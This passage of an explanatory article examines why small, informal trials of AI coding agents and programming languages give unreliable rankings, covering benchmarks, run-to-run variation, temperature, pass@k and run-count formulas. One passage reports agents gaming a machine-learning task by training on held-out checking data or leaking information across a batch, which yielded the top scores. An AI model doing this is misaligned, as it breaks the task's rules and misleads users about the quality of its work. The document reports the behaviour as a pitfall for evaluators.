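# What small, uncontrolled trials can show about AI coding tools and programming languages

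## What an informal trial is and what a claim of "best" asserts

AI coding tools write and change software from instructions in ordinary language. New versions appear every month. Most programmers who use them have a view about which is best, and many also have a view about which programming language the tools handle best. These views often come from an informal trial, in which someone gives two tools the same job, or gives one tool the same job in two languages, looks at the results and tells other people which won. Such a trial takes an evening and costs a few dollars. The ranking is usually much stronger than the evidence for it, and the reasons have less to do with AI than with what any comparison needs to support a general claim.

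### Models, harnesses and runs

The core of a coding tool is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text and code to produce text. The model needs a harness to open files or start programs. The harness is the program around the model that controls what input the model receives, which tools it can use and when it stops. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. A coding agent is a model and a harness that together can edit files and run commands.

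A run is one attempt by one such system at one task, from a fresh start. A task is a piece of programming work plus some way to judge the result. The usual way to judge code is with tests, short programs that call the new code with known inputs and check the results. The pass rate is the share of runs that pass. A tester can also record each run's cost and duration. Cost depends mostly on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that companies bill for. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* uses the same runs to measure score, cost and elapsed time. The score comes from tests and other graders, and the cost from token counts and the providers' prices. The tools, languages or settings being compared are the conditions of the trial.

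"I tried Claude Code" therefore leaves out a lot, including which model was used. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands into a terminal, lists results for several models running in Claude Code. Fable 5 passed 33.8% of the time, Sonnet 5 passed 14.6% and GLM 5.2 passed 5.1%, so the highest pass rate of the three was more than six times the lowest.

People just as often make the opposite mistake of naming the model and leaving out everything around it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and concluded that people evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. In Jarmak's view, many apparent model failures start elsewhere, such as in the harness or in the step that picks which files the model reads. Artificial Analysis accounts for this in its rankings, where each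 row is "an agent variant, not a model". The same model gets separate rows for different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before and while it answers.

### Taking "best" apart

Suppose a developer runs a typical informal trial, asking tool A to build a small booking site and then giving tool B the same request. A's site works at once, B's needs two corrections, and the developer writes a post saying that A is now better than B. Trials of languages are similar. A developer has one agent write the same small program in Python, Go and Rust, the Rust program fails to compile at first, and the developer posts that Rust is a poor fit for AI. A careful author may repeat the whole trial three times, but still picks the task, writes the request and judges the results, usually knowing which tool produced each one.

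Advocates of Elixir have claimed that it works best with AI, and other languages have their own advocates. What would have to be true for such a claim to hold?

A claim that a tool "works" needs a measure, such as correctness, cost, time, or how easy the code is to maintain later. Tools that score the same on one measure often differ on another. In Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, which reproduces the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet 5 at maximum effort in Claude Code and Grok 4.5 at high effort in Grok Build both have a pass rate of 12.4%, but the Sonnet 5 entry cost about $9,600 to run and the Grok entry about $2,100. Even large trials may cover only some of these measures. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* describes Yusuke Endoh's 600-run comparison of languages as a measure of generation cost and speed.

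Informal trials skip maintenance more often than any other measure, because people don't maintain a program for a year just to write a post about it. But there are ways to assess it sooner. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took AI agents' code changes that had passed the tests of a well-known bug-fixing benchmark and asked whether the projects' maintainers would accept them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. METR notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

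Code can pass a test and still fall short of what a project's maintainers require. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which maintainers of open-source projects set the requirements for merging a change. One task requires a C++ program to print all its warnings through a single helper function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the helper, so a test that checked only output would pass it. But a later change to the helper would change the first line of the warning and not the rest, and the maintainer's criteria rule the solution out.

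Calling X "best" also implies a comparison with alternatives. A developer who has compared X only with Python and Go hasn't learned how it compares with TypeScript, and can claim at most that X is the best of the three.

Which model comes out ahead can depend on the tasks. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 70% to 58% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming problems, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. On the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, Lu and colleagues found Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 13.4% to 6.3%. The two benchmarks also grade differently, so the tasks may not explain the whole reversal, but anyone who had seen only one of them would have confidently named a winner. Newer models show a similar but smaller reversal. In the comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by about three points on FrontierCode 2.0 and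 trails it by about three points on FrontierSWE v2, another coding benchmark. Gaps of that size may be partly due to chance.

The remaining term, "AI", has to mean a specific model in a specific harness at a specific reasoning effort. Lu and colleagues ran every model five times at every available effort level and reported each model at its best level. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but a poor guide to what users will get if they never change the setting. Anthropic's table compares Fable 5.2 at "xhigh" effort with Gemini 4 Carbon at medium, but it prints the effort levels in the cells, so readers can at least see which settings are being compared.

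With the gaps filled in, the claim might read:

> Model M at high effort in harness H passes the hidden tests in a larger share of runs when a small web service is written in X than when it is written in Python or Go. This result is for these 40 bug-fixing tasks, each of which exists in all three languages, under the same time limit.

Hidden tests are tests the agent cannot see while it works. This version of the claim is useful because it can turn out false, since someone can run the trial and find X in second place. Good leaderboard rows already come close to this form. The ones that Snorkel AI reproduces give the model, the effort, the harness, the date, and the pass rate with a margin of error.

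People choosing a language reasonably want to know how well X works with AI in general, not just on 40 bug fixes. A general claim about X and AI is best understood as a prediction that many narrow claims hold, across most models, harnesses and kinds of work. That prediction is meaningful, but it needs much more evidence than a narrow claim does, and an informal trial doesn't provide enough evidence even for a narrow claim.

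Such a trial can point to the wrong winner in four ways. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a single win may be luck. The few tasks in the trial may favor one tool or language and not represent other programming work. Something other than the tool or language being compared, such as the model inside the second tool, may also change and explain the result. Finally, the scoring may be faulty, because a test can reject a correct program or accept a broken one, and a person judging by eye may favor the tool they already like.

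### Benchmarks that score code by running it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. It is controlled to the extent that the people running it hold everything constant except the thing being compared, or measure what they cannot hold constant. Artificial Analysis, for example, says it tests all models "under identical conditions", with the same prompting strategy and criteria. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, described in the paper *Terminal-Bench* (2026), every task has its own computing environment, its own tests and a solution written by a human, which is good evidence that the task can be done. For version 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with far more time and computing power than the tasks needed, to find limits that would not affect the scores, and then gave every task the same eight-hour limit. When they change a task or its resources, they require everyone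 to run the agents again.

Languages need the same treatment. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from a team at ByteDance, tested nine models in three named harnesses. Each of its 1,632 tasks, in seven languages, had a separate container, which is a sealed copy of the software environment.

A benchmark can still have any of the four errors, but they are easier to find because other people can inspect the tasks, or at least the method. Scoring code mainly by running it is fairly recent. Before 2021, researchers mostly compared the text of a model's program with the text of a reference solution.

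Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued against judging generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. Two programs can look quite different and do the same thing, and in their data wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems. Each gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and the model writes the body. An answer counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which already contained solutions to existing problem sets.

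They also had to decide how many attempts a model gets. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they generated a larger number n for each problem (200 in their case), counted the c that passed, and computed

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With 10 attempts of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is already 0.53. OpenAI's model at the time, called Codex like today's harness, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

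A developer running an informal trial may retry a favorite tool until it works, up to four attempts, but give its rival only one, without noticing that this roughly compares pass@4 with pass@1.

HumanEval problems are a few lines long. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted tasks closer to a programmer's work. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that fixed a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and kept only the 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, 438,000 lines on average, and has to produce a patch (a list of edits).

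A program applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second group, with a median of 51 tests, checks that the rest of the project still works. The patch must pass every test, so one that fixes the issue but breaks an old feature gets no credit. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

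Both benchmarks are now outdated, but their scoring method is still used. By early 2026 the best systems solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers had checked. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it that February because faulty tests accounted for many of the remaining failures and models had seen some of the solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing the benchmark and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

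The benchmarks in use have changed quickly since then. Artificial Analysis launched its coding index in May 2026 with a selection from SWE-Bench Pro, then replaced that selection with DeepSWE in June, FrontierCode in October and FrontierCode 2.0 in November. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported coding scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE (InfoQ, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic used FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 for Fable 5.2.

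As of December 2026, the main measures are FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench (4.0 or 4.1). Terminal-Bench still scores a task as pass or fail by running tests. FrontierCode combines tests with other checks, some judged by a language model. A change that fails any blocking check gets zero, and one that passes them all gets between 70% and 100%. Artificial Analysis adds a third component, 124 questions about how existing code works, for a total of 322 tasks. Each agent variant in the ranking attempts every task three times, which makes 966 runs.

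## How much identical runs differ

If the developer with the booking site had given tool A the same request twice, with an empty folder each time, the site might well not have worked both times. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 16 everyday Java jobs, many of which came from interviews with programmers about their recent work. A language model plays either a relaxed or an irritable user for each job, which makes 32 test points. The researchers ran one configuration, a mid-range model called GLM-5.1 in their own harness, on all 32 points five times. It passed the automatic checks every time on 15 points, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

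By Podivilov and colleagues' counts, if you pick one of the 32 points at random and compare two of its five runs, they disagree about a quarter of the time. A developer who unknowingly compared GLM-5.1 with itself on one such job would see a winner in about one trial out of four. Podivilov and colleagues deliberately chose a model inconsistent enough to show this variation. A stronger model would probably vary less on the same jobs, but people also give stronger models harder jobs.

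### Drawing each token at random

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and, in normal use, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The conversion is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

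where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much probability goes to tokens other than the top-scoring one.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next moves, each treated as a single token: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates 20%, asks a question 14% and denies the request 2%. With the same scores, it looks up the order 87% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 45% at a temperature of 2.

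A coding agent makes thousands of such draws in a single task. If the top token had a 99% chance at every step, only about one run in 150 would pick it 500 times in a row, so two long runs would rarely produce exactly the same text.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number (the seed) into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. With the same seed, model, input and arithmetic, the text repeats exactly. A tester who controlled all four could remove this source of variation, but testers rarely do. Hydari and Iqbal point out that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only their best effort at repeating a result, because the machines and software behind the service can change.

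### Why temperature 0 does not fix it

As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at exactly 0, so software usually handles that setting by taking the top token every time. This removes the random draw, so many people who want repeatable results choose 0, but it isn't always available. *WatchPoint* (2026), a paper on agents that build web applications, notes that OpenAI's API rejects a temperature setting when the request also sets the reasoning effort.

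For users who can set the temperature to 0, the output still varies because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a script that adds eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in thousands of shuffled orders and gets 102 different totals.

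Thinking Machines Lab attribute the change in the order of additions from one request to the next to batching. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the chip splits up the additions. The rounding therefore depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. The effect on the scores is tiny, but it can swap the order of two tokens that nearly tie. Another common explanation is that graphics chips do many additions in parallel and include whichever finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab reject this for language models, because they multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a chip a thousand times and got exactly the same answer each time.

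To measure this, they sent an Alibaba model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that the batch no longer affected the order of additions, all thousand answers were identical. Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that they found the right cause for this setup.

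The fix slows the server down. A small job took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the fix, about 60% longer. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Their version also accepts a seed with each request, so even random draws can repeat. People who run an open model on their own server can therefore get repeatable text if they accept the slowdown, but the company that runs a commercial service makes that choice for its users.

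Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and version of the chips running a model can also change its answers, even when it always picks the most likely token. The effects were largest in models that reason at length before they answer.

Hosted models can also change between runs, because the company serving a model can replace it without changing its name or telling anyone. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the version of every harness and the name of every model, but they could not record which build of a model served them. If a developer tries tool A on Monday and tool B on Thursday, some of the difference in results may come from a change in the model.

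### How one token becomes a different program

In a chat, a different token often changes only the wording, but a coding agent acts on what it writes. Its tokens and the output of its commands become part of the input for whatever it writes next, so an early difference affects everything after it.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to change Django, a Python web framework, so that programs could loop directly over the pages of a Paginator object. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched only the file where it assumed the class would be. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the syntax,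 and the run failed. In the second run, the agent searched the whole folder, read more of the surrounding code and passed.

Identical runs usually diverge early. With the model DeepSWE-preview in a minimal harness, the typical pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the model's recommended temperature of 1.0. At temperature 0, the typical pair first differed at token 56, still near the start of runs that go on for thousands of tokens.

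The agent's environment also adds variation. *WatchPoint* tested whether automatic feedback helps an agent that has failed a task by running 50 web projects with and without the feedback, using the same model at temperature 0. The feedback came only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts were expected to match, but 113 of 980 tasks passed on the first attempt in one condition and failed in the other. The logs showed several causes. Sometimes the test server had not finished starting when the agent first contacted it. Some commands hit a 60-second limit in one run but finished in time in the other. The computer could also list files in a different order, which led the agent to edit a different one first.

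The paper goes too far in attributing the variation to events like these and not to the model. The model ran on a hosted service, and the Feynman test shows that batching can change a hosted model's answers even without timeouts. The count of 113 is also hard to interpret, because each project is a chain of 20 tasks that ends when the agent fails one of them twice. All later tasks then count as failures, so one early difference can change many results. Feedback that helps the agent pass a task also lets it reach later tasks it would otherwise never have tried. Better evidence comes from the projects in which the researchers had switched the feedback off in both conditions. One of these, built with the Next.js framework, went from half its tasks passed to none.

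Identical runs also differ in how much work the agent does. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), an agent did each of 27 tasks ten times on a tidy version of some code and ten times on a messy version. Its token use varied so much between repeats that the researchers treat a difference of about 10% on a single task as possible noise. The number of files it read varied even more.

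### Sixty thousand attempts at one benchmark

Over a large benchmark, some of these differences cancel out, because an agent that is unlucky on one task may be lucky on another. AgentLens combines its automatic checks with five scores from a language model that reviews each session into an index from 0 to 100. Over the five repeats with GLM-5.1, the index averaged 67.3, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single result from the average) of 0.94. The index varied little even though half of the 32 points were unstable.

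Podivilov and colleagues take this as a sign that a compact benchmark is enough, and they compare it with the experience of developers, who can usually tell after four or five sessions which agent is nicer to work with. They may be right about that, but the comparison doesn't extend to whether the code works, since the automatic checks caused about 60% of the variation in the index. Four sessions give a developer only four data points, while the stable figure is an average over 32.

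Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much variation is left when a benchmark has hundreds of tasks, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and the much larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developer recommends, which makes 12 configurations. Each configuration made ten complete passes, or sweeps, through the 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. The faulty tests that later led OpenAI to abandon this benchmark matter less here, because the same tests scored every sweep.

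Most published scores at the time rested on a single sweep. Over ten sweeps, the gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview in the minimal harness, for example, solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, but 28.8% in its worst sweep and 32.4% in its best. Someone who changed a line of the harness between those two sweeps could have reported a 3.6-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

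Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation in any configuration, and increased it in some. It also made DeepSWE-preview much worse in the minimal harness, where its score fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 stayed about the same (63.5% and 63.8%). A tester who sets the temperature to 0 for repeatability may therefore measure a worse agent than the one people use, and still not get repeatable results.

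The researchers also calculated how many sweeps, of 500 runs each, a tester needs to detect a real improvement 80% of the time. With the typical variation they observed, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 sweeps of each agent (4,500 runs), and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36 (18,000 runs). Detecting a 1-point gain would take 8 sweeps for the steadiest configuration and 51 for the most variable one. A gain of 10 points usually shows up in a single sweep.

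All three models are weaker than the best ones today, but newer models vary between runs too. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 14 models extend web applications through a series of ten requests, scored the results from 0 to 1, and averaged each score over three runs. Even with this averaging, they do not rank the top two, Claude Fable 5 at 0.694 and Kimi K3 at 0.684, because the gap is within the variation between runs. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 are only 0.001 apart, so another repeat could easily reverse their order.

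### Retries and reliability

Variation between runs isn't always bad for the user. A developer who can recognize a broken program can simply ask again. HumanEval's pass@k describes this situation, since one success in k attempts is enough. Its counterpart is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent made n attempts at a task and c of them passed, then

$$ \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

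and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, where pass@2 is 0.53, pass^2 is only 0.07. For k = 1 the two measures are the same.

DeepSWE-preview, in the harness its developers used for training, solved 34.4% of the tasks with one attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% all five times (pass^5). Bjarnason and colleagues report a narrower range for the stronger Devstral-2 in the minimal harness, which solved 63.5% with one attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% all five times.

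The DeepSWE-preview figures imply that, in five attempts at each task, the agent never solved about 47% of the tasks, always solved about 16%, and solved the remaining 37% in some attempts but not others. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would be expected to solve about 88% of them at least once and about half a percent all five times. Most of the instability is in that last group, and a person with one task to try usually doesn't know which group it belongs to.

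The right measure depends on how someone uses the tool. A developer who reads every result and can easily retry cares mostly about pass@k. If the agent works overnight and nobody checks its work, pass^k is the better guide. Jarmak treats success on one attempt, success with retries and success on every attempt as separate questions, and recommends storing the outcome of each attempt so that a tester can answer any of them later.

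### One task, 52 runs for each pairing

Bjarnason and colleagues counted passes and failures across many tasks. A team that wants an agent for its own work usually has one task in mind, and it cares about the quality of the result as well as whether it passes. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this case by repeating a single machine-learning task 584 times in September 2026.

The agent's job is to edit a working program so that it better predicts whether an American airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program uses eight facts, such as the carrier, the route and the departure time. The agent can train on 100,000 flights from 2005, check its progress on 100,000 flights from 2006 and run 40 experiments. The final score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million other flights from 2006 that no agent sees. Random guessing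 would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The starting program scores 0.7148.

In the main experiment, the two researchers combined three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. They kept the data, instructions, computing budget and type of machine the same. Then they ran the three harnesses 52 times each with GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash.

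In the main experiment, the highest and lowest average scores among the six pairings were 0.0095 apart. Runs of a single pairing varied more than that, with a typical standard deviation of 0.0107. When the researchers retrained and rescored a finished program, its score changed by only about 0.0002, so the variation came from what the agents wrote rather than from noisy scoring.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every set of three runs of one harness with every set of three runs of another on the same model. The harness with the lower average over 52 runs came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of these comparisons, depending on the harnesses and the model. A coin toss would pick the worse one 50 percent of the time. They estimate that reliably telling the harnesses apart on a single model takes 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. These estimates are for the widest gap on each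 model, which they picked after seeing the results, so telling two closer harnesses apart would take more runs.

Which harness did best also depended on the model. These are the average scores:

| Harness | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7456 | 0.7513 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7441 | 0.7446 |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7403 | 0.7455 |

With GLM-5.3 Flash, pi has the lowest average and OpenCode the highest. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, their positions are reversed. Changing from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 improved pi by 0.0152, more than twice as much as either of the other two. The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, and both comparisons start from the same GLM-5.3 Flash runs, so they treat it as something to test again. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any claim about a harness if the claim doesn't name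 the model.

Across all three harnesses, the larger model scored 0.0091 higher, a gap that would be very unlikely in this many runs if the models performed equally well. But a tester who ran each model once would have found the smaller one ahead 28% of the time. At list prices, the larger model cost about fifteen times as much per run.

Identical runs also varied in cost. In an earlier round with three runs per pairing, Hermes did the same job for $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. Across the 25 pairings with complete records, the most expensive of the three runs typically cost about 2.2 times as much as the cheapest.

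The seven highest scores in the main experiment came from runs in which the agent broke the rules. It did so in 10 of the 312 runs, either by training its program on the 2006 flights, which it was supposed to use only for checking, or by building the program so that each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. Without these ten runs, the top score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695, while the gap between the pairings' averages hardly changes. A person who runs an agent many times and keeps the highest-scoring program is therefore likely to keep one that breaks the rules, unless they read the code first.

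Retrying works well once rule-breaking attempts are excluded. The researchers calculated what happens if a team makes three attempts, rejects any that break the rules and keeps the one that scores best on the checking data. The typical result on the hidden flights was 0.0081 better than with a single attempt, nearly as large a gain as from using the more expensive model. With ten attempts, the gain was 0.0136. Retrying mostly protects against bad luck. Going from one attempt to ten raised the weakest results (the bottom 5%) about three times as much as the strongest. The researchers worked out this policy after the runs were finished and have not tested it on new ones. Still, the calculation shows that three attempts can be enough to get a good program but far too few to tell which harness produces better ones.

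These results come from one task and one dataset, and the sizes of the effects may be quite different elsewhere. The effects changed even when the researchers ran the same programs on flights from 2007. The programs kept about a third of their improvement over the starting code, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.0107 to 0.0060. The gap between the pairings' averages shrank even more, from 0.0095 to 0.0021. Repeating the flight task, however many times, cannot show which harness would do better at fixing a bug in a web server.

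## How many runs a comparison needs

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka would need dozens of runs to tell their harnesses apart, because results varied more between identical runs than between harnesses. A tester can estimate how many runs a comparison needs before spending any money, using some algebra and a rough idea of the pass rates.

### What one success shows

A coding agent that passes a task on its only attempt may have a pass rate of 100 percent on that task, or it may have a pass rate of 30 percent and have been lucky. A confidence interval is a range of pass rates that fit the result. Over many trials, the method used to calculate a 95 percent interval gives a range containing the true rate 95 percent of the time.

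For passes and failures, the exact method of Clopper and Pearson allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end of the range. The lower end is the pass rate at which a result this good or better would happen 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would happen equally often.

An agent with pass rate $p$ passes a single run with probability $p$, so after one pass in one run the lower end is 2.5 percent. The upper end is 100 percent, because a perfect agent would have passed too. An agent passes $n$ runs out of $n$ with probability $p^n$, so the lower end is

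$$p^n = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/n}$$

Three passes out of three give a lower end of 29 percent, ten out of ten give 69 percent, and twenty out of twenty give 83 percent. To raise the lower end to 95 percent, the agent has to pass 72 times in a row. When some runs fail, calculating the lower end takes a computer, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that does it.

| Result | Observed pass rate | 95 percent interval |
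|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 79% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a quicker formula for benchmarks with many questions. It uses the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value. For an observed pass rate $p$ over $n$ questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. A model that gets 65.5 percent of 5,000 questions right has a standard error of 0.7 points, so its interval runs from about 64 to 67 percent. The formula fails on tiny trials. For three passes out of three, it gives a standard error of zero, even though the agent could still fail on a later run.

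### Two tools, a few runs each

Suppose tool A's true pass rate is 70 percent and tool B's is 50 percent. With one run each, A passes and B fails in 35 percent of trials (0.7 × 0.5), and B passes and A fails in 15 percent (0.3 × 0.5). The other half are ties. When there is a winner, it is the worse tool three times in ten.

Repeating the trial makes the comparison more reliable, but slowly. With three runs each, A comes out ahead 54 percent of the time, B comes out ahead 17 percent, and the rest are ties. With ten runs each, B still comes out ahead 12 percent of the time.

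A trial can show a winner even when two tools are equally good. If both pass 50 percent of the time and each gets three runs, one will finish ahead in 69 percent of trials.

Even a clean sweep, in which A passes all three runs and B fails all three, isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. Researchers usually call a result significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when the choice of tool made no difference. In that case, the three passes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs. Two of the 20 possible combinations give one tool all the passes, so a sweep would happen by chance 10 percent of the time. Three runs of each tool therefore can't reach significance, whatever the outcome. Four runs each can, but only with a sweep, which would happen by chance 2 times in 70.

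### The formula for run counts

The number of runs a trial needs depends on its power, the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent.

Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. For a tool with pass rate $p$, the variance of one run (the square of its standard deviation) is $p(1-p)$, and the variance of an average over $n$ runs is $p(1-p)/n$. Variances of independent results add up, so the gap between the two observed pass rates has the standard error

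$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

If the tools were equal, the observed gap would exceed 1.96 standard errors in one direction or the other 5 percent of the time. A tester who accepts that risk announces a winner only when the gap is larger than that. If the tools really differ by $\delta$, the observed gap varies around $\delta$, and in 80 percent of trials it is larger than $\delta - 0.84\,SE$. To detect the difference 80 percent of the time, the tester therefore needs $\delta - 0.84\,SE$ to equal $1.96\,SE$, which means $\delta = 2.8\,SE$. Squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives

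$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{\delta^2}$$

For rates of 70 and 50 percent, the numerator is 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46 and the denominator is 0.04, so each tool needs about 90 runs.

| True pass rates | Runs of each tool |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | about 17 |
| 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| 70% and 50% | about 90 |
| 70% and 60% | about 350 |
| 70% and 65% | about 1,370 |

Halving the gap $\delta$ between two pass rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. A tester who can't estimate the pass rates can use $4/\delta^2$, which covers the worst case, where both rates are near 50 percent.

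The same reasoning works for cost, time or any other measure that varies continuously. If both tools have standard deviation $s$, the number of runs for each is

$$n = \frac{16\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

where 16 is twice 7.84, rounded up. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used this rule for their run counts. It also gives the nine sweeps that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated for a 2-point gain, since their typical standard deviation was 1.5 points and 16 × 1.5² / 2² is 9.

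The three Hermes runs that cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 have a standard deviation of $0.44. With that much variation, detecting a difference of $0.20 per run would take about 77 runs of each tool. But three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably. For measurements that follow a bell curve, a standard deviation computed from three runs is less than half its true value 22 percent of the time. Jarmak cites a recommendation from reinforcement learning research to use at least 20 pilot runs for this estimate.

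The formula also needs a value for $\delta$. Jarmak advises using the smallest difference that would change the decision, and writing it down before the results come in. A team that would switch tools only for a 20-point gain does not need a trial that can detect a 5-point gain. If the team can't do enough runs to detect the difference it cares about, Jarmak advises narrowing the claim or giving no verdict. When a trial is too small to detect a difference, finding none is not evidence that the tools are equal.

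Published comparisons often use too few runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examines agent evolution, in which software repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score higher. Across 171 results collected from nine papers, the new method typically beat its closest rival by 3.4 points, but only six of those results averaged more than one run of the method.

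Zeng and colleagues ran such methods many times to measure the variation. Detecting a 3.4-point lead with 80 percent power takes about 5 runs of each method on a spreadsheet benchmark and about 23 on Terminal-Bench. When they simulated a Terminal-Bench comparison of four methods with one run each, the truly best method came first 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for picking at random.

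### Giving both tools the same tasks

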